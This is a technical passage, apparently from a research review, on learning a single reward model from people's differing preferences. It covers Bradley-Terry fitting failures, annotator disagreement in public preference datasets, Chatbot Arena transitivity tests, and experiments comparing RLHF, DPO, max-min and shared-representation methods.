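Four out of five people prefer the longer answer whether it is 6 or 38 lines longer. A reward based only on the number of lines would have to treat the smaller difference as much less important, and would predict that the paragraph beats the short answer 57 percent of the time instead of 80. Both paragraphs contain typos and the other two answers, the short one and the full page, don't, so giving typos a positive weight raises the rewards of both paragraphs and improves the fit on their comparisons with the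 short answer. That improvement outweighs the worse fit on the one comparison between the paragraphs.

This also violates pairwise majority consistency. The four people's ranking is the majority ranking, and a weighted sum of the two features can reproduce it, for example by adding 1 for each line and subtracting 1 for each typo. But another weighted sum has a lower loss, so the fit returns that one instead. With free scores, the fit would have returned the majority ranking.

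In general, as Halpern and colleagues explain, every comparison affects the same small set of weights, and the fit mostly follows the comparisons that have the largest effect on the total loss. A unanimous comparison can have little influence if the two responses differ only slightly in their features. That small difference also limits the error in the example, where the reward predicts a 53 percent win rate for the paragraph that should never win. But a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model would magnify the effect of even this small gap in reward.

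More flexible rewards don't automatically fix the problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure occurs not only with weighted sums but also with richer classes of reward with shared parameters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that Hollender and Kraiczy also showed how to keep the usual training method and enforce both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, by appropriately reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss. In the typo example, counting the comparison between the two paragraphs 1.5 times is enough to give typos a negative weight. Using the logarithm of the number of lines, which makes 2, 8 and 40 lines almost evenly spaced, also solves the problem there.

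### Adding more features

Adding features should help if the failure comes from having too few, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features also expose disagreements that no single score can represent.

The argument divides the loss into two parts. Let $p$ be the actual win rate for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be the average win rate over all the pairs that the features can't distinguish from it. If $L^*$ is the loss of a predictor that knows every win rate, then

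$$L(r)-L^*=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the features fail to distinguish. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits the win rates that the features still capture.

The paper illustrates this with the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities (a over b, b over c, c over a). Suppose a has features (1, 0), b has (0, 1) and c has (1, 1). A reward that uses only the first feature must give a and c the same score. The average win rate of a and c against b is one half, so the cycle disappears and the whole loss is embedding loss. A reward that uses both features can give all three different scores, but it still can't fit the cycle, so the whole loss is agreement cost.

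However, the total is the same in both cases, about 0.057 per pair. More generally, with unlimited data, richer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss if they keep all the information in the coarser ones and the model is flexible enough to learn a score that doesn't depend on the added ones. The theorem shows that as features are added, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises, but the total can still fall.

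In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), the two terms did move in opposite directions, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Adding features can't worsen the best possible fit, so the rise in loss beyond that point presumably comes from limited data or imperfect training, but it is still a practical reason to limit the number of features. The paper also proves that training the features and the score together isn't guaranteed to find the best balance.

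A shared reward function can lose agreement with voters even without a majority cycle. The five voters' majorities form no cycle, but no single score fits their win rates, even if one of the three voters who prefer brevity swaps b and c. The paper's more detailed bound includes this kind of mismatch, while its main result counts only cycles. Features that separate the three responses will expose the conflict between brevity and substance even in a population with a clear majority ranking.

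### What people need to have in common

In the typo example, all five people disliked typos, but the pooled reward still favoured them. Agreement about a feature isn't enough if that feature varies together with something people dispute. If the developer instead collects answers of every length both with and without a typo, comparisons between different lengths favour typos exactly as often as they oppose them, so they cancel. That leaves the comparisons between answers of the same length, which everyone decides against the typo, so the fitted weight on typos is negative.

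A broader guarantee follows from Aouad and colleagues' result for normally distributed feature differences. No one's tastes count negatively in the weighted average, so if everyone's weights favour one response over another, the fitted reward does too. This holds even if longer answers tend to contain more typos. The guarantee doesn't cover the typo example because lengths of 2, 8 and 40 lines are far from normally distributed.

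The reward also needs features for whatever people dispute. If annotators compared only long answers with typos against short answers without them, and the reward couldn't use length, it would learn from the four people who like long answers that typos are good. Pooling can help even when people disagree about length, but only if the model can separate their opinions about length from their opinions about typos.

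When those conditions hold, a developer can pool people's labels on any feature they all value in the same direction, even if they care about it to different degrees. Everyone's comparisons then help estimate the shared preference. Fitting a separate reward for each of four equally large groups leaves only a quarter of the labels for each, which doubles the random error in the weight on typos. On length, one person wants the opposite of the other four, so more pooled labels only make the compromise more precise. If the developer knows who gave each label, a reward could share weights on the features people agree about and keep separate weights for length.

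## What annotated datasets show about these conditions

Whether pooled training suits a population depends on what its members want and on how the developer collected their labels. Public datasets show how many people label each pair, how often they disagree and what they disagree about. But most of the theorems are about win rates among several responses to the same prompt, and hardly anyone has measured those.

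### How many people label each pair

Many preference datasets still have only one annotator per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that this is true of HH, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and of PRISM. PRISM's 1,500 participants rated responses to value-laden prompts and, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), received no guidelines on what makes a response good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

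| Dataset | Size | Annotators per item | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 comparisons, 115 annotators | 1 | Compare two responses |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons, 1,500 annotators | 1 | Rate two to four responses |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs, about 1,000 annotators | 3 to 5 | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | 4 | Choose a response or a tie, and say how strong the preference is |
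| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, 3,603 annotators | At least 10 on 2,582 of the prompts | Choose the best of four responses |

PRISM comes close to the setting of the theorem about single labels, because one person's ratings order all the responses to a prompt.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected, has the most annotators per prompt. Choosing a favourite from four responses shows only that it beats the other three, not how those three compare. These choices therefore give the share of people who rank each response first, which Xiao and colleagues' preference matching requires, but not a full comparison matrix. The shares are also imprecise. With ten annotators, the standard error is about 15 percentage points when the true share is 60 percent.

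Developers who collect several labels usually keep only the majority's choice, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement.

### How often annotators disagree

Annotators disagreed about which response was better on about 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. On 11 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2's, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

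We can translate these rates into rough population splits if we assume that every pair divides people in the same proportion and nobody calls a tie. With a 60–40 split, four annotators would disagree on 84 percent of pairs. With an 88–12 split, they would disagree on about 40 percent, close to the MultiPref figure. Real pairs vary, and the MultiPref figure leaves out mild disagreements, but the typical pair seems less divisive than the five voters' choice between a and b. A single label would then usually match the majority. But at 88–12, with one label per comparison, a response that a majority prefers to each of eight others would win all eight comparisons only 36 percent of the time.

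Agreement was lower in *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence in which three annotators gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39 percent of items, exactly two agreed on 53 percent, and all three differed on 8 percent. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agreed 57 percent of the time. The paper calls this a high level of consistency by comparing it with random guessing, a low standard under which all three would agree only 6 percent of the time.

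Some published agreement statistics are much higher. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Using all the labels, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. But the paper *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 0.71 for helpfulness scores, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports more than 0.8 for every part of a later set of 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and other languages.

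Filtering explains at least part of the difference in HelpSteer2's case. Nvidia removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. It also collected up to five annotations per sample and kept the three that agreed most. If there were only two possible answers, at least three of any five people would give the same one, so keeping those three would make any population look unanimous. It would also have the same effect as the majority vote in Copeland RLHF. Scores from 1 to 5 can preserve some disagreement, but a high kappa after such filtering is still weak evidence that people agree.

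### What they disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
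| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

The researchers developed the categories on 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and checked them on 50 more, so the percentages are rough. They also had to infer the causes of disagreement from the responses. But response length is the most common cause in both datasets, well ahead of annotator errors, which suggests that disagreement isn't mostly carelessness.

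*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote and found that only 5.9 percent mentioned stylistic factors, which the paper attributes to guidelines that told annotators to focus on substance. The paper counts length and complexity separately from style, so the 5.9 percent doesn't include the most common cause in the table, and the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

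Disputes over length are a likely source of non-monotone data, because someone who wants detail may rank every longer answer above a short one, as two of the five voters do. Nobody wants errors, but some annotators miss them, so more labels would help resolve disagreements about errors.

People often disagree about which response is better when the prompt asks for creative writing, is ambiguous, or makes a request that a model might refuse. They are more likely to agree when one response is clearly better. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified only pairs of responses that people disagreed about, so their figures don't measure how often each kind of prompt causes disagreement.

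### When annotators disagree with themselves

Two annotators can give different labels without wanting different things. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person i chooses a over b, and let $\bar p$ be the average across people. Independent labels from two random people conflict with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Two independent labels from the same person conflict, on average, with probability $\mathbb{E}[2p_i(1-p_i)]$. The difference is

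$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathbb{E}\big[2p_i(1-p_i)\big]=2\operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

When option a wins 60 percent of comparisons, two people's labels conflict 48 percent of the time. This is true whether everyone has a 60 percent chance of choosing a, or 60 percent of people always choose a and the rest never do. If the same person labels the comparison twice, the labels conflict 48 percent of the time in the first case and never in the second. So disagreement between people shows that their preferences differ only if it exceeds the rate at which they contradict themselves.

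Developers rarely repeat questions to measure that rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on separate occasions. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Based on their reading of the content, the researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", answers with no real opinion behind them, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They selected the cases for inconsistency, so the 44 don't show how often people contradict themselves.

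In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

The typical annotator's ratings differed by at least 15 points on 37 percent of similar pairs in PluriHarms and 56 percent in PRISM. Across all similar pairs in PRISM, the rate was about a fifth, so the more consistent half of the annotators must have supplied most of the pairs. The 56 percent therefore describes people with few pairs each and is an unreliable estimate. We also can't convert any of these rates into $p_i$, because a 15-point difference in ratings may not change which of two responses a person would choose.

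The less consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency didn't simply average out. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence of bias. The scale may explain part of the gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer who drops these annotators as unreliable also drops many of the people with more permissive views.

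### Bradley-Terry in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena has enough votes to test Bradley-Terry directly, although the votes compare models over many prompts instead of responses to one prompt. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to compare, for each pair of models, the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by each model's results against shared opponents. If Bradley-Terry holds, the two should match, apart from chance.

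For models from different labs, the log-odds of one beating the other in direct votes nearly matched the log-odds implied by their results against other models. The direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each increase of 1 in the implied log-odds. The rise was 1.28 for two versions of the same model, 1.23 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.10 for other pairs from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

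Related models give similar answers, so people compare them on the few details that differ. Psychologists have reported since the 1960s that people tell similar options apart more sharply. Correlated tastes have the same effect. A newer release with 135,634 votes on 53 models showed the same pattern, with less certainty.

These departures break monotonicity, but only slightly. In the fitted model, a score gap between two versions of one model counts 1.37 times as much as the same gap between unrelated models. Suppose two versions have scores 0.5 apart, about the average gap between related models. The better version then beats the worse one 66 percent of the time, while an unrelated model that scores just above the better version beats the worse one only 62 percent of the time. If people compared all three pairs equally often, the Borda order would contradict the majority only when the unrelated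 model beat the better version with less than about 51.5 percent of the votes. On the real leaderboard, adjusting for related models moved no model by more than three places.

A good average fit can hide poor fits on particular pairs. Results for individual pairs varied about 1.7 times as much as they would if votes were independent and followed the Bradley-Terry model. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examined sets of three Arena models in which the first beat the second by majority and the second beat the third. The fitted ranking kept that order in only 77 percent of cases. The other 23 percent could come from majority cycles, pairs with few votes or win rates that aren't monotone, and the percentage doesn't separate these causes.

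A reward model scores responses to a single prompt, and training often compares two responses from the same model. These may be as alike as related models' answers. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in people's comparisons of summaries. Score gaps counted 1.17 times as much when one model wrote both summaries as when different models did, but the effect didn't appear when they analyzed only the training portion of the data. So nobody yet knows how well Bradley-Terry fits comparisons between responses to a single prompt, which is how developers use it. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation" that often works well, based on practical experience.

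### Cycles and monotone win rates

No one appears to have published a test of monotonicity on people's comparisons of language-model responses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which proposes a ranking method for Arena, assumes strong stochastic transitivity.

Claims that real preferences contain cycles also rely on older research. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) cites choice experiments published in 1969 and 2017 as evidence of intransitive preferences. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) lists reports of intransitive patterns in psychology and competitive video games. These studies show that cycles can happen, but the experiments that Shah and colleagues cite suggest that strong transitivity usually holds. We can't learn from either body of research how people choose between two chatbot answers.

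In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), three language models judged long answers, and their preferences formed cycles in 4.7, 12.2 and 15.3 percent of the cases tested. These models may not share people's inconsistencies, so the rates aren't a substitute for human data.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) uses a second criterion besides weak stochastic transitivity. It supposes that each choice follows some consistent ranking, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. Whoever prefers a to b and b to c must then prefer a to c, so

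$$P(a\text{ beats }c)\;\ge\;P(a\text{ beats }b)+P(b\text{ beats }c)-1$$

If everyone in a population has a consistent ranking, their pooled win rates always meet this condition, even if the majority preferences form a cycle. If the same population judged every pair and the win rates still clearly violated the condition, disagreement between consistent people couldn't explain the violation.

The main obstacle to such tests is that datasets have too few labels per pair of answers. MT-Bench has human votes on models' answers to 80 test questions. The version in *OSCAR* (2026) has 1,689 votes on the first answers of six models, or about 1.4 votes for each pair of answers to the same question. MultiPref has four labels per pair, which is still too few to distinguish a 60–40 majority from a tie.

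A test of monotonicity would need at least three responses to the same prompt, with many independent labels on every pair. To detect the five voters' pattern, it would have to show that a majority prefers a to b and that b does better than a against c. An 80 percent chance of confirming the 60–40 majority for a over b takes about 150 labels. The second part takes fewer, because b always beats c while a beats c 60 percent of the time, and 20 labels on each of those two pairs would nearly always reveal a gap that large. If b beat c only 70 percent of the time, the second part would take about 280 labels on each pair.

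Even confirming that majorities are transitive takes many labels. Most tests look for violations, so a dataset can pass just because it has too few labels to reveal any. Toyoda's test instead requires positive evidence of weak stochastic transitivity. By his formula, a dataset of three responses with a 60–40 split on every pair would need about 200 labels per pair for a roughly 80 percent chance of passing. He leaves a test of strong stochastic transitivity to future work.

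*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether win rates could rise steadily with the difference between two items' Borda scores, without assuming a particular curve. The paper applies the test to language models' choices, but it would also work on people's labels. However, data that fail the test could still be monotone. Shah and colleagues give an example with four cars that is monotone even though no single score per car can produce its win rates.

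A developer could make such a study cheaper by comparing the same kinds of answer on many prompts, such as two lines, a paragraph and a full page. A few labels per pair on each prompt would then be enough to test the average win rates, although opposite patterns on different prompts could cancel out in the average. Recording who gave each label and repeating some questions would also show how much of any departure came from individual labelers answering inconsistently.

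### How tastes vary

Whether the learned reward follows average utility depends partly on whether disagreement is symmetric. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected relevant data by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Three were hand-picked, with two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them. The fourth was a default response from a Llama model. Most prompts concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing security ("survival") to emphasizing individual autonomy ("self-expression").

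People's average choices had a single peak near the balanced position, with many people on every side. Symmetric tastes would produce this pattern, but each average covers only about seven choices per dimension if the prompts were divided evenly. People who chose at random among the three hand-picked responses would also cluster around the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the apparent variety in values may be noise. The survey also didn't measure how much anyone would lose from a response they disliked, so its results don't rule out cases like the Pell Grant.

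The stronger assumption, that personal tastes have the same joint distribution for every pair of responses, looks false. Bakshi and colleagues studied PRISM ratings of responses that appeared together on one screen and found that the unexplained parts of the ratings had a correlation of 0.50 when the responses came from two versions of one model, but 0.14 when the models were unrelated.

Another open question is whether people choose more reliably when they care more, as the guarantees about distortion assume. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked a related point in HelpSteer3, where annotators report how strongly they prefer a response. It set one annotator aside, kept the pairs where the others all agreed on the better response, and checked whether the remaining annotator chose the same one. That annotator agreed 3.65 percentage points more often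 when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. Reported strength is therefore somewhat informative, but the effect is small, and it concerns agreement between people, not how consistently one person would repeat a choice.

### Where the responses come from

The best guarantees for standard RLHF require the developer to draw both responses independently from the reference model. PRISM doesn't meet this condition because its opening responses come from 21 language models. Community Alignment departs from it by design. One model writes three deliberately different responses together, so each response makes similar ones less likely. The fourth is a default Llama response.

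Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave up independent sampling because it often produced no responses with certain values. When they drew sets of four responses from each of 21 models on their survey's prompts, between 60 and 80 percent of the sets contained no response with traditional values, or none with survival values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15 to 60 percent on average, and the share with a survival response from 30 to 53 percent.

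Agreement rates depend on what models write as well as on what people want. Two people with opposite religious views may agree about which of two secular answers to a question about grief is clearer. Their labels would look like shared preferences, and a pooled reward could fit them well, but only because neither person saw a religious answer.

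## What training experiments show

Nobody knows the average utility of real annotators, so we can't check directly whether a reward learned from their labels follows it. Researchers instead simulate annotators with known preferences, or use one model both to supply the labels and to judge the results.

### Simulated people with known preferences

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on "digital twins", language-model imitations of real survey respondents. Each of their 200 twins draws on one American's answers to about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each respondent's answers and recorded the probability that the model chose each response.

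They then fitted each twin's tastes with weights on 2,880 text features and took the average of the 200 sets of weights as the population's true mean utility. To produce training labels, they drew twins at random and generated each twin's choices from a Bradley-Terry model with that twin's weights. They fitted an ordinary pooled reward and a sign-estimator reward to the same kind of data.

The angular error is the angle between the learned weights and the true average weights. It is 0 degrees if they point the same way and 90 if they are unrelated. The disagreement rate is the share of the 43,834 pairs that the learned reward ranks differently from mean utility. Aouad and colleagues repeated the test after moving every twin's weights further from the average.

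| Spread of tastes | Standard fit, angle | Standard fit, disagreement | Sign estimator, angle | Sign estimator, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 11.6% | 41.6° | 8.2% |
| 2 times | 65.9° | 12.6% | 43.4° | 8.9% |
| 2.8 times | 70.9° | 15.4% | 47.1° | 10.0% |
| 3.5 times | 74.4° | 18.2% | 49.7° | 11.2% |

If the compared responses differed equally in all directions of feature space, the 63-degree angle would reverse 63/180 of the pairs, or 35 percent. The actual disagreement rate is 12 percent, about a third of that, so these responses must differ mostly in ways that the learned reward weighs about right. A trained policy may write responses that differ in other ways, and the reward could then be wrong more often.

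The pooled reward does fairly well here, ordering 88 percent of pairs the same way as mean utility. But the twins mostly agree with one another. On a typical prompt, two random twins' choice probabilities differ by only 10 percentage points, perhaps partly because one language model plays all of them. So a reward that learned only what the twins have in common could also score well.

Most of the 12 percent error probably comes from something other than disagreement between the twins. Doubling the spread of tastes quadruples its variance, yet the standard method's disagreement rate rose by only one point. Another possible source of the error is having too few labels to estimate 2,880 weights. It's hard to judge how much this contributes, because the paper describes a dataset of 20,000 comparisons but reports its main result for 200,000. A test with 200 identical twins would help, since any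 remaining error couldn't come from differences in taste.

The sign estimator's lead of 3.4 points at the original spread might likewise partly reflect how training minimises the two losses. The lead grows to 7.0 points at the widest spread, which is better evidence that the sign estimator works better when people disagree. The twins' tastes didn't have to be symmetric around their average, so the method can help even when its theorem doesn't apply. The paper's text reports a 40 percent reduction in disagreement with the true mean, but the figures in its table give 29 percent at the original spread.

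The simulated people also resemble the twins only loosely. On held-out pairs, the fitted weights' predictions had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.08 from the recorded probabilities. Aouad and colleagues call this a good fit, but predicting 70 percent when the true probability is 30 percent gives about the same divergence. The comparison of the two methods is still valid because the fitted population's mean utility is known exactly, but it is weaker evidence about the survey respondents.

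### The objective and the optimiser

After learning a good reward, the developer still has to train a policy on it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) varied both steps in *Preference learning made easy*. They started with Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, and fine-tuned it on responses from two datasets, Anthropic's HH and OpenAssistant. For each dataset, they trained a judge to predict which of two responses people prefer, then replaced the human labels with the judge's. They used the same judge to score each trained model against the model it started from, so "works" here means winning those comparisons.

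Many of their training runs use an objective of the form

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[h\big(P(y\text{ beats }y')\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ comes from the policy being trained, $y'$ comes from the starting model, and $h$ is an increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, the policy maximises its win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds and the probabilities come from Bradley-Terry, then $h$ turns them back into $r(y)-r(y')$. The policy can't change $r(y')$, so maximising this difference is the same as maximising the reward, as standard RLHF does.

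The preference probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry reward, from a general preference model that reads both responses together, or from the judge itself. Zhang and Ranganath trained each combination with four values of $\beta$, from 0.001 to 1. These are the average win rates over the four values:

| Source of the probabilities | Function $h$ | HH | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward | Log-odds (standard RLHF) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
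| Bradley-Terry reward | Unchanged | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| General preference model | Log-odds | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| General preference model | Unchanged | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| The judge itself | Log-odds | 49.0% | 48.4% |
| The judge itself | Unchanged | 61.3% | 59.3% |

With the logarithm as $h$, the averages were between 40 and 54 percent on HH and about 60 percent on OpenAssistant. Standard RLHF had the highest average on both datasets. It also had the highest single win rate on each, but by less than the reported error. Zhang and Ranganath emphasise that no variant won consistently and that RLHF fell well short of what its exact solution should achieve. In 19 of the 72 settings, the trained model lost to its starting point more often than it won.

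Training on the judge's own preferences with log-odds was the worst option in the table, although training on those preferences should have been best because the same judge scored the results. Log-odds become very large when the judge is nearly certain, which may make training unstable. Standard RLHF may also have an easier signal to learn from, because it can ignore the rival response. The other variants compare each response with a single sample from the starting model, so their training signal depends on that sample.

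Zhang and Ranganath found that, across all 72 settings, the final training loss was significantly related to the win rate (p = 0.00008), but $\beta$, the choice of $h$ and the source of the probabilities were not. They conclude that success at optimisation predicts performance better than the choice of objective does. Some relationship between loss and win rate is expected, because the training loss already includes a version of the win rate. The result also shows that many runs didn't come close to the best solution of their own objective, so we don't know whether the choice of objective would matter if they had.

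The experiment tests how much assuming Bradley-Terry hurts performance. On HH, the Bradley-Terry reward agreed with the judge on 81.4 percent of pairs and the general preference model on 85.2 percent. But for two of the three choices of $h$, policies trained on the Bradley-Terry reward did at least as well on average as those trained on the general preference model. On OpenAssistant, whose annotators rank all the responses to a prompt, the Bradley-Terry reward was more accurate, at 82.8 percent against 80.5. Losing a few points of accuracy seems to matter less than whether training succeeds. All the policies for a dataset started from the same model, so a strong base model can't explain the differences between them. However, a single judge stood in for everyone, so the results don't show how any particular group of people would fare.

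These runs test the general preference model on which Nash learning relies, and it gave no consistent advantage over an ordinary reward. They don't test Nash learning itself, which also trains the rival that these runs keep fixed. Nash learning's stronger guarantee on average utility assumes that training finds the equilibrium, and we can't take that for granted if training often fails to maximise a win rate against a fixed rival.

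DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but Zhang and Ranganath show that lowering the DPO loss can lower the win rate. The loss covers only the recorded pairs, so training can improve how the model ranks the responses in those pairs while making it more likely to write a poor response that nobody compared. A developer should therefore use win rate, not loss, to choose which version of a DPO model to keep.

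### What a high win rate leaves out

An even simpler method uses no reward at all. The developer fine-tunes the model on the responses that annotators chose and discards the rejected ones. If both responses in each comparison come from the starting model, and $w(y)$ is the win rate of response y against that model, Zhang and Ranganath prove that the fine-tuned model's win rate against the starting model is

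$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_y\,w(y)\big]$$

The gain depends on how much the starting model's responses vary in popularity. Suppose it writes a, b and c equally often for the five voters. Then $w$ is 0.57 for a, 0.63 for b and 0.30 for c. After fine-tuning on the chosen responses, the model's responses are 38 percent a, 42 percent b and 20 percent c, which raises the win rate to 54 percent.

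A model that always wrote b would win 63 percent of comparisons. A win rate is an average over the responses a model writes, so against a fixed rival, no mixture of responses can beat the best single one. A developer who selects models by win rate therefore has no reason to keep variety, even if people have different favourites.

Zhang and Ranganath argue that a win rate is the only evaluation that follows from preference data alone. In their account, an evaluation must rise with the share of people who prefer the model's response, and it must weight prompts, responses and competing responses by how often they occur. Those requirements exclude any measure of whether the same people lose every time. To measure that, the developer has to know which group each label came from.

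### How small a minority can be

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, uses this information to help the worst-off group. It fits a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$, then trains one policy on

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}$$

This replaces average utility with a goal that can justify lowering the average to help one group. It also makes a small group's reward depend on that group's labels alone. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an experiment in which most simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20 percent of the labels before the policy served it roughly as well as the majority.

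Their alternative, shared-representation training, learns a common set of traits from everybody's labels and gives each group its own weights on them:

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u$$

Here $\theta_u$ holds the parameters of group u's reward, each column of $B$ describes one trait, and the entries of $w_u$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The policy still maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

They compared the two methods on two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The majority wanted them concise, and the minority gave 70 percent of the weight to positive sentiment and 30 percent to concision. In the second, a small Qwen model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correct answers 20 percent of the weight, but the majority otherwise wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score:

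| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, a max-min policy scores 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On reviews, the original method gets steadily worse as the minority shrinks, with no sharp point of failure, and it scores well below 0.808 even at 20 percent. On mathematics, it does much better at 15 percent than at 10, but also better at 1 percent than at 5, which is hard to explain by the amount of data. The results may vary a lot between training runs, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

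Sharing traits helps most when labels are scarce, but on mathematics, separate rewards for each group do better once the minority reaches 15 percent. This fits the argument for sharing only the features that groups value in the same direction. Both groups of reviewers like concision, so the majority's labels also help estimate the minority's reward. In mathematics, the groups have opposite preferences on the trait they care about most and share only a mild preference for correct answers. The benefit of sharing depends on common preferences that Mukherjee and colleagues built into the simulated groups.

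Their theory overstates the benefit of shared training. The error bound for a reward trained only on one group's labels shrinks with the square root of the number of those labels, so it is ten times as large for a 1 percent minority as for the whole population. Their bound for shared training shrinks with the total number of labels, even for the smallest group. That can't hold in general, because the group's own weights $w_u$ appear only in the loss on its own labels. If a group supplied no labels, a million labels from other people wouldn't show which traits it values.

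Max-min training also requires identifying the worst-off group. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed for this can grow with the inverse fourth power of a measure of the difference between the groups. At that rate, halving the difference would require 16 times as many comparisons. Neither main experiment includes an ordinary pooled reward, so the results don't show how much a minority would gain over standard training.

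### Discovering the groups

The max-min experiments assume that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. A mixture method estimates the groups from the labels. It starts with a guess about which annotators belong together, fits a reward to each group, uses the rewards to revise the guess, and repeats the last two steps. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting models with hidden categories.

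Aouad and colleagues tried an EM method on their simulated people, each of whom labelled five pairs. Fitting two groups gave a more accurate estimate of mean utility than a single pooled reward, but results got worse with three or five groups. The sign estimator did better than all of them, although it doesn't use information about who gave which label. Aouad and colleagues suggest that splitting the data leaves too few labels for each group, or that EM converges to a poor solution.

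Pairwise labels may also contain too little information to identify hidden preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that when each person makes only a limited number of binary comparisons, even infinitely many people aren't enough in general. Rankings of three or more responses are enough, even if incomplete. A developer who wants to discover groups should therefore ask annotators to rank several responses, as InstructGPT's developers did, and keep each ranking intact instead of splitting it into anonymous pairs.

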